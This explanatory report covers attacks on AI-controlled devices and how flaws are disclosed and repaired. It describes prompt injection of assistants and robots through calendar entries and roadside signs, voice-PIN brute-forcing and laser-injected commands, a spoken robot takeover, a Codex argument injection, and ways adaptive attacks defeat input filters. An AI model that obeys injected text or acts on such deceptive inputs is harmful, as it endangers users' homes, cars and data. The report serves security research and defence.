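A spoken PIN is a stronger check if the device limits the number of attempts. The August Smart Lock Pro set no limit when Sugawara's team tested it through Google Assistant. Each attempt took about 13 seconds, so a program could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 36 hours, and one eventually opened the lock. With a limit of three attempts, which Alexa enforced, the chance of guessing a random four-digit code is 0.03%.

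The team also tested voice control of cars. Ford required a PIN to unlock or start the car but did not limit the number of guesses either. The researchers could start the engine remotely, but it stopped as soon as they shifted out of Park. With a third-party service for Tesla cars, they could unlock the doors without a PIN but could not start the car without its key. In both cases, the car's own safeguards prevented an attacker who had fooled the voice assistant from driving away.

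Asking users to confirm sensitive actions, Google's main response to the calendar attack, works whether or not the model has been misled. A spoken confirmation adds almost no protection against an attacker with a laser, who can inject "yes" as easily as the command. Requiring a tap on an unlocked phone would stop this attacker. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should also generate the confirmation message and name the exact action, because a misled model might describe opening a window as something harmless. Users who receive frequent requests could still get used to approving them without reading.

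Nassi and colleagues propose stopping the model from calling other agents once it has read outside data, unless the user agrees. They also suggest running each request twice, with and without the outside data, and checking with the user when the planned actions differ. For a question about today's meetings, neither run should operate a window. This comparison would be less useful when the outside data should change the action, such as when the user asks the assistant to set the heating according to the calendar. They estimated the benefit of these defenses but did not measure it.

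Separating commands from observed text is harder for a robot in a public place. Burbano and colleagues point out that a household speaker could accept commands only from family members, but a self-driving car may have to obey a road worker with a handwritten sign. Even perfect separation would not stop all of the researchers' attacks. In the CloudTrack test, the sign put the name of a police department on a civilian car, which was false information about the scene rather than an order. The drone would have to check the name against other evidence, such as the car's model or markings.

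Burbano and colleagues argue that a robot should judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation. They discuss filters and further training for this but test neither. For some physical actions, a maker doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement. For example, a separate program can stop a vehicle whenever a distance sensor detects an obstacle in its path, without processing the text on any sign.

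## What device-hacking contests and hacker conferences contribute

The Unitree takeover became known through a stage demonstration and a few press reports, and no paper gives another laboratory enough detail to repeat it. Much of what the public hears about hacked devices comes from such events. They usually involve real products, unlike many academic studies, but their findings depend heavily on what the organisers reward.

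### What each format rewards

Pwn2Own is a prize contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, a branch of the security company Trend Micro that buys information about software flaws and passes it to the makers. Contestants attack fully updated products using previously unreported flaws. The rules for the January 2026 car contest allow three ten-minute attempts, and the attack must run automatically once it starts. A win shows that an attack is possible but not how reliable it is, since an exploit that works half the time would succeed at least once in three tries with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

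GeekPwn, the stage show organised by KEEN, lets contestants choose their own targets. GeekPwn (2016) accepted almost any smart device, as long as the attacker took control of it or obtained data from it under realistic conditions, for example without having tampered with it beforehand. This allows attacks that organisers would not foresee if they set fixed categories. The judges must decide what is realistic, and the format probably favours attacks that an audience can see working.

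At DEF CON, volunteers run hands-on areas called "villages". The AI Village hosted the MLSEC contests, and the Car Hacking Village lets people practise on vehicle electronics. Villages mainly spread skills, and visitors can learn a lot without discovering anything new.

Black Hat and the Chaos Communication Congress select talks from proposals. Reviewers look for something new that a speaker can explain in a short slot. They do not normally check the data behind it, which referees of a scientific paper should do. The security company Pentest-Tools.com, in *We brought AI Pentests to DEF CON. Here's what practitioners actually said*, compares Black Hat to a trade show with hundreds of commercial booths, while DEF CON had ten.

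### From GeekPwn to GEEKCON

KEEN held the first GeekPwn in 2014. Two years later, at its Silicon Valley session, Ian Goodfellow and Alexey Kurakin presented their printed adversarial photographs, and the security researcher Clarence Chio demonstrated a software framework for attacking machine-learning models. The prizes that GeekPwn reports went to ordinary exploits. Nick Stephens won the largest, 350,000 yuan, for chaining flaws to run his own code in a Huawei phone's trusted execution environment. The phone used this environment to protect fingerprint recognition, so an attacker who controlled it might get past the check without a fake finger.

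According to GeekPwn (2017), Goodfellow's talk drew the organisers' attention to AI errors that hackers could exploit, and they added an AI category the next year. Contestants could enter under "PWN AI" by making an AI system stop working or decide wrongly, or under "AI PWN" by using AI as the tool, for instance to imitate a voice. To attract contestants, the organisers suggested ideas such as opening a phone with any face and making a car miss an obstacle, but these were not results. The 2018 event included CAAD and the picture that misled Amazon's celebrity recognition. By 2025 the event was called GEEKCON, and the robot takeover was its best-known demonstration.

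Spectators can't always tell whether a model or the software around it has failed. GeekPwn's 2017 announcement mentions that someone had once unlocked a phone with a nose, but doesn't explain how. The fingerprint matcher may have wrongly accepted the nose, or the contestant may have changed the software that used the matcher's result. The audience would have seen the phone unlock in either case. The table sorts the better-documented demonstrations.

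| Demonstration | Event | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Printed adversarial photographs | GeekPwn 2016 | A research model |
| Code in a Huawei phone's trusted execution environment | GeekPwn 2016 | Software |
| Event host identified as Arnold Schwarzenegger | GeekPwn 2018 | A commercial model |
| Remote break-in to Tesla's Autopilot | Black Hat 2018 | Software |
| Taped glasses on an iPhone's owner | Black Hat 2019 | Face ID's attention check |
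| Voltage glitch on Tesla's driving computer | Chaos Communication Congress 2023 | Hardware |
| Replaced face template in Windows Hello | Black Hat 2025 | Software; the matching worked correctly |
| Spoken takeover of a Unitree robot | GEEKCON 2025 | A language-model agent and probably the software around it |

### Pwn2Own Automotive 2026

The car edition of Pwn2Own took place in Tokyo in January 2026. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the organisers paid $1,047,000 for 76 zero-days, including $215,500 to the winning team, Fuzzware.io. The table counts the attempts listed in the three daily posts. It may miss one, because Childs mentions 30 entries on the first day but lists 29.

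| Target | Attempts | Successes | Basic prize offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head units (a car's screen and stereo) from Alpine, Kenwood and Sony | 35 | 32 | $20,000 |
| Chargers for electric cars | 35 | 30 | $40,000 to $60,000 |
| Tesla's infotainment system | 1 | 1 | $25,000 to $150,000 |
| Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system for cars | 1 | 1 | $40,000 |
| Tesla's Autopilot computer | 0 | 0 | $200,000 to $500,000 |

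Most of the flaws were familiar. Several teams used buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for and overwrites neighbouring memory. Others found passwords built into the software, or settings that the device ran as commands. In the only Tesla entry, the French company Synacktiv used two flaws to attack the infotainment system through its USB port. One leaked information from memory, and the other let the team write outside the permitted area. Attackers often need both kinds of flaw because modern systems place programs at random addresses, and a leak can reveal where to write.

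The success rate of 64 in 72, or 89%, does not mean that 89% of such products are insecure, because teams prepare for months and register only when they expect to win. The attempts were also concentrated on a few products, with 31 of the 72 targeting two head units.

### Why no entry attacked a perception model

None of the listed entries tried to make a car misread a sign, a lane or an obstacle, because such an attack, however dangerous, would not qualify for a prize under the Zero Day Initiative's rules. A successful entry must change how a program runs so that it executes the attacker's instructions or, in some categories, retrieve protected information. When a network misreads a sign, the software still runs as written, so the attack does not meet these requirements.

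The Autopilot prizes follow the same rule. They reward running code on the driving computer, and the largest is for a fully remote attack that gains unrestricted control. Tencent Keen Security Lab's exploit that turned a Tesla's steering wheel is the kind of attack they reward, but the lab's picture that started the wipers would not have qualified. Contestants also work on a bench unit, which is a car's electronics without the car, so they could not drive it past an altered sign.

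The voltage glitch used to break into Tesla's driving computer would not qualify either, because the rules exclude physical access unless a category allows it. Nobody tried for the Autopilot prizes, but this is weak evidence of how secure Autopilot is. The teams may have found it too hard, or decided that a $20,000 prize for hacking a head unit was a better use of their time.

The Zero Day Initiative's October 2026 rules for phones explicitly exclude fake masks and fingerprints, so the photographs that unlock many Android phones would not win a prize. In the category for coding agents (language-model programs that write and run software), it excludes prompts that merely persuade the model to do something harmful. The entry must exploit a flaw in the agent's own code and should work whichever model the agent uses.

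The rules give no reason for these exclusions, but excluding such attacks makes judging easier. Judges can see whether attack code runs, and the maker can find and correct the faulty lines. A mask that works on one person may fail on another, so a fair contest would need many enrolled faces and many attempts. The two kinds of test have little in common. The Galaxy S26 rejected a printed photo in Which?'s tests, but all seven attempts to hack it at Pwn2Own in October succeeded.

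### Pwn2Own Ireland and the use of AI to find flaws

Contestants in Cork won $1,262,000 for 98 zero-days in October 2026, according to Heute's *Hacker knacken Handys und kassieren 1,2 Millionen*. The Irish contest had paid $1,024,750 for 73 zero-days the year before, according to Childs (2025) in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*. The categories changed between the two contests, so the increase does not show whether devices became less secure.

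Dotekomanie's *Hackeři prolomili Pixel 10 a odnesli si přes 560 tisíc dolarů* (2026) reports that teams beat 51 of 63 "targets", which must mean attempts, since the rules list only about 20 products. Three of four attempts on Google's Pixel 10 succeeded. The Japanese team Ikotas Labs received $300,000 for the first, and two other teams received $150,000 and $112,500. The prize for a remote attack on the Pixel was six times that for one on the Galaxy S26. KultureGeek's *Pwn2Own : le Pixel 10 et le Galaxy S26 compromis* explains that "remote" covers both web pages opened in the phone's browser and short-range radio such as Bluetooth, so some of these attacks may require the attacker to be nearby.

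AI products were among the targets. On the first day, Ikotas Labs used an argument injection to exploit OpenAI's coding agent Codex, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026). In this type of attack, the attacker supplies text that becomes an extra option in a command the program runs. Improving the model's behavior would not necessarily prevent it. Coding agents had first appeared as targets at the Berlin contest in May, where teams found 47 zero-days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026).

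It is harder to establish how many contestants used AI to find flaws, because the published results usually give the type of flaw but not how it was found. The entry rules became stricter between January and October, possibly because of a surge in AI-assisted entries, though the organisers do not say so. In January anyone could register, apart from the usual legal exclusions. By October a contestant needed at least $15,000 in past payments from the Zero Day Initiative, with up to ten exceptions, and could submit no more than five entries.

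AI's role in finding and reporting security flaws was a topic at DEF CON 34, held in Las Vegas from 6 to 9 August 2026. Synack (2026), a security company, announced a panel at which four companies that run reward programmes for reporting flaws would discuss how AI affects the number and quality of reports. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which sells AI models, told the conference that such models had helped find more than 500 flaws in open-source software, some of which had gone unnoticed for years, according to Rioja24's *La inteligencia artificial transformará radicalmente el trabajo en los próximos dos años*. Rioja24 did not report how many of the flaws were serious.

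In a Pentest-Tools.com survey of 158 security practitioners, 87.8% of those who use AI to generate findings said the findings need significant manual checking. The company sells AI testing, and its product manager said language models do well at the start of a test and in writing the report, but tend to invent things in between. In that middle stage, a tester has to establish whether an attacker could reach a suspected flaw. Pwn2Own avoids the problem by requiring entrants to produce a working attack.

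Published flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. Attackers exploited 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. AI probably contributed to the rise in discoveries, but the totals alone don't show how much. Separate research cited in the article found that attackers had exploited only 1% of AI-discovered flaws.

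### From the stage to a patch or a paper

Organisers say their events make products safer. The clearest cases involve software. At the first Pwn2Own, in April 2007, a contestant took over an Apple laptop through a flaw in the QuickTime media player, and Apple fixed the flaw in early May. Tesla also fixed the main flaw behind Tencent Keen Security Lab's steering attack, but it began doing so in 2017, the year before the lab's talk at Black Hat. The lab's private report therefore probably did more for security than the talk, although the talk and the later paper taught other researchers how the car worked.

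Overlaps between entries are better evidence that contests are useful. In Pwn2Own, a collision occurs when a team uses a flaw that another contestant or the maker already knows about. In Tokyo, 29 of the 64 successful entries involved a collision. If several teams independently find the same flaw within a few months, criminals could find it too, so fixing it takes a real opportunity away from them. However, contestants tend to look in the same easy places, and contests may miss harder flaws.

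The same results also show that known flaws can go unrepaired. At least six entries against the Kenwood head unit used an "n-day", a flaw that was already known. The contest uses fully updated products, so Kenwood had evidently not repaired these flaws. TrendAI (2026), Trend Micro's business division, states that makers increasingly neglect to repair the flaws reported to them. When heise online's *Pwn2Own Automotive Competition* (2026) described the Tokyo results, it was not yet known whether any of the 76 zero-days had a patch.

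Ideas for attacking models have mostly passed from academic research to contests and conferences. Kurakin and Goodfellow had already published their paper when they appeared at GeekPwn in 2016, and CAAD later borrowed its rules from an academic competition. Some CAAD teams then published their methods, so the contests also contributed to research. But there is no comparable record of fixes. The taped glasses shown at Black Hat in 2019, for example, led to a white paper but no known fix.

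### How the evidence compares with academic work

The main strength of contests is realism. Pwn2Own entries must work against products on sale in their default settings, unless the organisers have approved an unusual configuration. Most published attacks on road signs targeted research models, and most of those that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars failed. A contest that accepted such attacks would have exposed this weakness quickly.

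Academic studies usually have larger samples than contests. A contest result normally rests on one unit and at most three attempts, while Sugawara and colleagues, for example, tested their laser on 17 devices at measured distances. A maker can learn from such tests where the attack stops working, but not from a single success on a stage. Sample size matters less for a software flaw, since every unit with the same version contains the same faulty code. One success is weak evidence for an attack on a model, because light, distance and the person's face all affect the result.

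Device makers can reproduce a Pwn2Own attack more easily than outsiders can. A winner must hand over a working exploit and a written explanation, and the October rules require the relevant code with line numbers and comments. The maker therefore receives more than most scientific papers provide, including the papers describing the sign attacks that Wang and colleagues had to rebuild. Outsiders get only a line or two about each entry until the Zero Day Initiative publishes the details.

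Both kinds of work underreport failures. Scientific journals tend to prefer attacks that succeed. Pwn2Own listed eight failed attempts in Tokyo, but these were mostly exploits that did not work in time, and there is no list of products that teams searched for months without finding anything. KultureGeek warns against ranking brands by the results, since a product missing from the list of successes may not have faced a comparable test.

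### Secrecy, showmanship and sponsors

Contest prizes may lead researchers to look for flaws they would otherwise never have looked for, but they also give researchers a reason to delay reporting them. An entry can win the full prize only if nobody has already reported its flaws to the maker. The organisers announced the Tokyo targets on 16 October 2025, 97 days before the event. If a researcher found a flaw that day and saved it for the contest, the maker might not have heard of it for more than three months.

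Showmanship affects what people remember. In Tokyo, a Finnish team installed the computer game Doom on a fast charger, and in Cork another team ran it on a printer. Running Doom proves that a team can run its own code on the device, but it doesn't show what harm an attacker could do. Manipulating the signals between the charger and the car is less entertaining but more useful to know about, and the contest paid an extra $10,000 to teams that also did this.

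Press reports can exaggerate further. heise online called the Tokyo contest a debacle for carmakers such as Tesla, but only one of the 72 listed entries attacked a Tesla. That attack required access to the USB port and reached the infotainment system, not the brakes or Autopilot.

Sponsors often supply the targets. Tesla has supported the contest since 2019, and the charger maker Alpitronic joined for 2026, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (2025). Nvidia sponsored the Berlin contest and had its own category there. All four listed attempts on Alpitronic's charger succeeded, and a contestant from IBM broke one of Nvidia's products.

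A sponsor could benefit more from the choice of what contestants may attack. The Tokyo rules excluded relay attacks, which thieves use to extend the signal of a car key. They also excluded the payment terminal and the mobile connection of Alpitronic's charger. The organisers may have had good practical reasons for these limits, and nothing shows that the sponsors asked for them. But a success rate covers only the targets and methods the rules allowed.

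Trend Micro has its own interest in the contests because it gains ownership of the exploits and explanations, which it uses to protect its customers before manufacturers release fixes. By its own account in Heute, its customers are protected on average 115 days before everyone else. Its method, "virtual patching", blocks known attack patterns while the flaw remains. This may help a company with a vulnerable server, but it is unlikely to help the owner of a car stereo much.

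### China's restrictions

Chinese teams were once among the strongest at Pwn2Own. According to GeekPwn's 2016 announcement, KEEN was the first Asian team to win there and had won more prizes than any other. In 2018 China stopped its researchers from taking part, and that year's contest was much smaller. Pwn2Own itself excludes residents of countries under a United States embargo.

China's regulations on flaws in network products, in force since September 2021, made it harder for Chinese researchers to return to Pwn2Own. A maker has to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Researchers may not give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker. Pwn2Own requires winners to give these details to Trend Micro, a Japanese company that makes almost none of the targets. A Chinese researcher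 who finds a flaw in a Tesla can therefore report it to Tesla, but can't enter it in the contest without breaking the regulations.

GEEKCON, held in Shanghai, avoids this conflict, so it can serve Chinese researchers in a way that foreign contests cannot. The regulations also restrict publishing a flaw before the maker has repaired it and forbid releasing tools made to exploit it. This may be one reason the accounts of the robot takeover are so vague, although Pwn2Own also withholds details at first. The reporting duty matters to users everywhere, because the ministry can learn of a flaw while the devices that contain it are still unprotected.

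## Reporting a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair

On the last day of Pwn2Own in Tokyo, Childs listed a heap-based buffer overflow in a Sony head unit, so Sony's programmers knew what kind of mistake to look for. A tester who finds a sticker that makes a car misread a sign cannot identify a faulty line of code, so the tester's report has to give the maker enough detail to reproduce the misreading.

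### What the report must contain

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts, including people who file or receive such reports. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the team they need to know the model, its version, the product the user reached it through and, because laws differ by place, the user's location. Of these details, most forms collect only the model's name.

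The survey mainly concerns general-purpose AI such as chatbots. A report about a physical device needs more:

- the device's model, hardware generation, software version and settings and, for face recognition, how the owner enrolled
- the altered input, both as a file and as the printed or displayed object, with its size and material
- the distances, angles, light and speed at which the tester tried it
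- every attempt in order, including the failures, with what the whole device did each time
- the result for an unaltered sign or face under the same conditions
- what the tester knew about the model, and how many queries the search took

A maker may be unable to reproduce a reported flaw if it tests a different generation of the hardware. For example, an engineer who tried McAfee's tape on a Tesla with newer Autopilot hardware would have concluded that the report was wrong.

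The attack's success rate also matters, because a maker who expects a model flaw to behave like a software bug may conclude from one failed attempt that the report is wrong. If an attack works 85% of the time and the maker tries it three times, there is a 39% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.85³).

The reporter should also state whether the attack is already public. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities, but the only forms that include this question are those of Google and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports between finders and makers.

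### Whom to tell, and how long to wait

The device's maker is the obvious recipient of a report, but the model may come from a supplier, such as Mobileye, whose other customers may have the same flaw. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass a report to several companies at once. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw. Their reporting form, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and can be used to send one report to many developers, agencies and databases. They have not yet measured whether using it leads to faster repairs.

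Several teams that attacked cars found that some makers never answer. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) notes that vendors occasionally reject a report without discussion and deal with the problem quietly. In such cases, the reporter needs a date after which to publish anyway.

The waiting period before a flaw is made public is mostly set by custom. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, Google's Project Zero after 90 and the Zero Day Initiative after 120. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) write in *Securing AI* that disclosure practices like these, developed over 40 years, have often shortened the time between discovery and repair.

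A disclosure deadline works for a software flaw because the maker can write a patch before the deadline expires. To repair a model flaw, the maker may have to collect new pictures, retrain the network and check that it still reads every other sign, and the attack may still work, only less often. Waiting for a complete fix could therefore delay publication indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to publish the measurements on the agreed date and withhold the printable attack pattern, though this gains limited time if others can compute their own.

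Ma and colleagues also withheld the brands of the cars their attack worked on. This makes those cars harder to target, but owners cannot find out whether their car is affected.

### Why a misread sign rarely gets a number

The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) keeps the main international catalogue of publicly known security flaws. Each flaw gets a number and an entry that names the affected products and, where possible, the version that fixes it. An owner can then check whether a device has the fix by comparing version numbers.

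In March 2020 CERT/CC published a general warning that attackers can make neural networks misclassify inputs. Its examples include the stickers that led a Tesla into another lane. The warning describes the problem as a flaw in the training algorithm, gradient descent. It names no vendor or fixed version, and CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. Its severity score is 0, but only because the factors used to calculate the score were left blank.

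In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), Spring, Galyardt and two colleagues at the centre then considered what would happen if such flaws received CVE numbers. One difficulty is deciding whether to number every sticker, every model, or the training method that all the models share. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) prescribe a single number when a shared function cannot be used securely. Read literally, this could give most neural networks in the world the same number, which would not help an owner decide anything.

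These rules took effect on 25 August 2026. They forbid refusing a number solely because the product uses AI, and a flaw should get one whether or not a fix exists. Two other provisions make a number less likely:

- A physical attack normally counts only if the product has a security feature, or its maker has made a claim, that defends against it.
- Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique normally doesn't count, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.

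A phone's liveness check is a security feature against photographs, so its failure to reject one seems to qualify under the first provision. But the check is also an imperfect detector, so the second provision may exclude that failure. The case for sign recognition is weaker, because carmakers do not normally present it as a defence against stickers. Under the rules, doubtful cases should generally be assigned a number, and others should accept a maker's own judgement that a flaw is a vulnerability.

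The CVE Program's *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025) attributes a flaw in Microsoft's face sign-in to inadequate handling of "adversarial input perturbations" and rates its severity 5.1 out of 10. It lists the first repaired build of each affected Windows version, such as 26100.3775 for Windows 11 24H2. Microsoft could name a repaired version because at least part of the repair was an ordinary software rule outside the model that requires a face to be visible to the colour camera. According to heise online's *Windows*, Microsoft did not explain exactly how the attack worked. Outsiders can therefore check whether they have the update, but not whether it stops the attack.

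CVE entries like this are rare. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025 and classified about 670 (0.52%) as adversarial AI. About twice as many concerned ordinary flaws in the software that AI products depend on. The agents may have misclassified some entries, and the adversarial AI category covers much more than misread images.

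Minutes of the CVE Board record a working group's view that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for keeping models out of the CVE catalogue. NVIDIA sells AI products, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its position fits Windows Hello, where the application needed an update. But if a carmaker repairs a flaw by retraining the network, owners need to know which version they have.

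### What bounty programmes pay for

Many companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Under its terms on Bugcrowd, a platform for such programmes, Tesla may pay less if an attack is unreliable or depends on unusual conditions. Most attacks on road signs fit that description because they depend on light, distance and the printed pattern. Someone reporting such an attack has a better case for full payment if they measure its success rate over the car's whole approach to the sign than if they send a video of a single success.

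Google (2023) judged reported flaws by their consequences. Its criteria accepted misclassifications that an attacker could reliably trigger in a security control, but excluded cases in which users only got false or forbidden answers in their own sessions. A flaw that lets an attacker fool a face lock would therefore qualify more easily than one that mislabels a personal photo.

Bounty terms can also protect the researcher. Tesla's *Product Security* invites researchers to apply for approval and register a car for research. According to the copy of its policy on FireBounty, Tesla will not bring a copyright claim against an approved researcher who gets past a security mechanism in good faith, as long as the researcher does not access other code. This promise does not cover someone who takes apart a second-hand driving computer without approval.

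### What the law requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new types of vehicle in the European Union and other places that apply it. A manufacturer must have a management system for assessing risks, testing defences, monitoring attacks and responding to them in a reasonable time. It must also report to the approval authority at least once a year. An annex lists threats to consider, mostly involving false messages, networks, software and stored data, and the manufacturer must add any other relevant risk. So much research on altered signs has been published that a carmaker would find it hard to argue they are irrelevant. But the regulation does not settle whether a sticker on public property is a cyberattack on the car, and it sets no attack success rate above which the manufacturer must make a repair.

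The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers phones, smart locks, speakers and most other connected products, but not cars approved under EU vehicle rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They report through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. For a vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 2027.

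This duty applies only when a flaw is used maliciously. A researcher who unlocks his own phone with a photograph does not trigger it, but a thief who does the same might, if the maker learns of the theft and accepts that the weak liveness check is a vulnerability. The deadline for the final report also suits model flaws poorly, because the 14 days never begin if the maker never produces a repair or a workaround.

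The EU's AI Act deals with the problem most directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and, where appropriate, to have measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". After an amendment in July 2026, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

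Many of the devices that researchers attack fall outside Article 15. Face recognition that only confirms a person's claimed identity, as in a phone or door lock, is not on the list of high-risk biometric uses. For cars, the Act leaves the requirement to future vehicle legislation. The article covers camera systems that search a crowd for wanted people, but does not define how much robustness is appropriate.

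In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking the technical locks on copyrighted software. An exemption permits this for good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, in a setting designed to avoid harm. The Librarian of Congress reconsiders the exemption every three years and last renewed it in 2024. It covers "computer programs", but it is unclear whether a file of weights counts as a program, or whether a tendency to misread stickers counts as a security flaw. In the 2024 review, the Librarian declined to add an exemption for research into the bias and trustworthiness of AI. The security exemption does not protect researchers from claims under hacking laws or contracts.

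### Training on the attack, or filtering it out

CERT/CC called adversarial training the only well-tested defence. The maker computes adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as:

minimise over *θ* the average of max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*

The weights are *θ*. The inner maximisation is the same attack as before, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the inputs that the attack produces. If the attack takes seven gradient steps, each training step takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

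In tests on small colour photographs, an ordinary large network labelled 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 87.3% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about eight percentage points, and the network still failed on more than half of the pictures under white-box attack.

Adversarial training adds computation on the maker's computers, not on the device. According to a survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, it is practical even for microcontrollers, where heavier protections are not. However, Mądry and colleagues found that small networks gain less from it. It also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, so a network trained against faint noise over the whole picture may still fail against a bright sticker.

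Input filtering cleans the picture before it reaches the network, for instance by compressing it, blurring it or removing areas that look like a patch. It doesn't change the network, and it is cheap and easy to add to a finished product. CERT/CC warns that filtering fails against an attacker who knows about it, because he can take the filter into account when he computes the attack.

### A guarantee against one patch

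A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer for a given picture. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives such a proof for a single patch up to a set size, whatever its pattern or position.

The defence uses a set of blank masks, arranged so that any such patch lies completely under at least one of them. The classifier labels the picture once with each mask applied. If all the labels agree, the defence returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every mask in the set to it in turn. It returns the minority label if the classifier gives that same label to all of these double-masked pictures. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

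Suppose the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, one mask covers it. With that mask in place, no attacked pixels remain, so the classifier gives the correct label whichever second mask is added. If a different first mask produces a wrong label, the second round rejects it, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. The defence therefore always returns the correct label.

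A tester can check the condition on clean pictures without computing any attack. With 36 masks, the model must label 666 masked copies of each picture (36 with one mask and 630 with two). The share of test pictures that pass is the certified accuracy. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the picture, PatchCleanser's ordinary accuracy was 83.9% and its certified accuracy 62.1%. The difference of 21.8 percentage points comes from pictures that it labelled correctly without an attack but with no guarantee against one.

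In a picture cropped to a sign 75 centimetres across, 2% of the area is a square about 10.6 centimetres on each side. McAfee's short strip of tape would fit inside it, but RP2's separate stickers and full posters break the assumption of one small patch. The guarantee might not help even against the tape, because two masks can hide the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8, and a picture of a 35 mph sign then fails the condition. The proof also concerns a classifier, so it does not establish that a car's detector will find the sign.

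### Attacking the defence itself

A defence without a proof of security needs an adaptive test, in which the tester designs a new attack with full knowledge of the defence, because repeating the old attack shows only whether the defence stops that attack.

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked by making the gradients useless to an attacker, and the team broke six completely and one partly. One of the broken defences resized each picture at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame before classifying it, so a pattern computed for one size and position usually failed at another. The designers of this defence had come second in Google's 2017 contest with the same idea.

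The team defeated the defence by averaging the gradient over many random sizes and positions, as Athalye's group had done for the toy turtle. Accuracy fell to zero, even though the team counted a picture as misread only if the classifier got it wrong ten times in a row. The defence had protected against attackers who did not expect the randomness. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2020 that most existing filters against patches also failed when the attacker took them into account.

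Designers who test their own defences can miss attacks that would defeat them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 published defences in 2020, although the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. A different team should therefore do the test, and it should first check that its attack works. As the team allows larger changes to the picture, the attack's success rate should eventually approach 100%. If the rate stays low, the attack is probably faulty, and its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

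An adaptive attack on a device need not use gradients. After Microsoft's update, a tester would have to present a convincing face to the colour camera as well as the infrared one, and measure how often it passes both checks.

### The retest

1. **Repeat the original attack on the old version, then on the repaired one.** Without the first half, a faded print or different light could pass for a successful repair. Wang and colleagues made a similar check before testing cars with attacks they had rebuilt. On research models, their versions of RP2, SIB and FTE succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. The cars' resistance was therefore not simply due to bad copies. To show with 95% confidence that an attack now works less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 independent failures in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

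2. **Run an adapted attack.** The tester computes new patterns against the repaired model, or against the best surrogate available, and includes any filter in the calculation. The report should give the time and number of queries spent, because a repair that raises the cost from ten minutes to a month is useful even if the attack still succeeds.

3. **Measure normal performance.** A repair can spoil the device's ordinary work, as NutNet did when it hid nearly all real signs from the detector. Smaller losses are harder to notice, so the tester should give both versions the same pictures and count the answers that changed. If ten pictures changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, chance is an unlikely explanation (about 1 in 1,000). The test should include difficult conditions, since Microsoft's repair cost its users face sign-in in the dark.

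4. **Test later software versions.** An ordinary patch normally stays in the code, but a maker who retrains a network replaces weights throughout it, and the old weakness may return. The tester should keep the pattern files, the measured conditions and the unaltered control, and print fresh copies for each major release. When a maker replaces the whole network, as Tesla did when it moved to end-to-end driving, the old stickers may fail simply because they no longer transfer. The tester then has to compute new ones before calling the flaw repaired.
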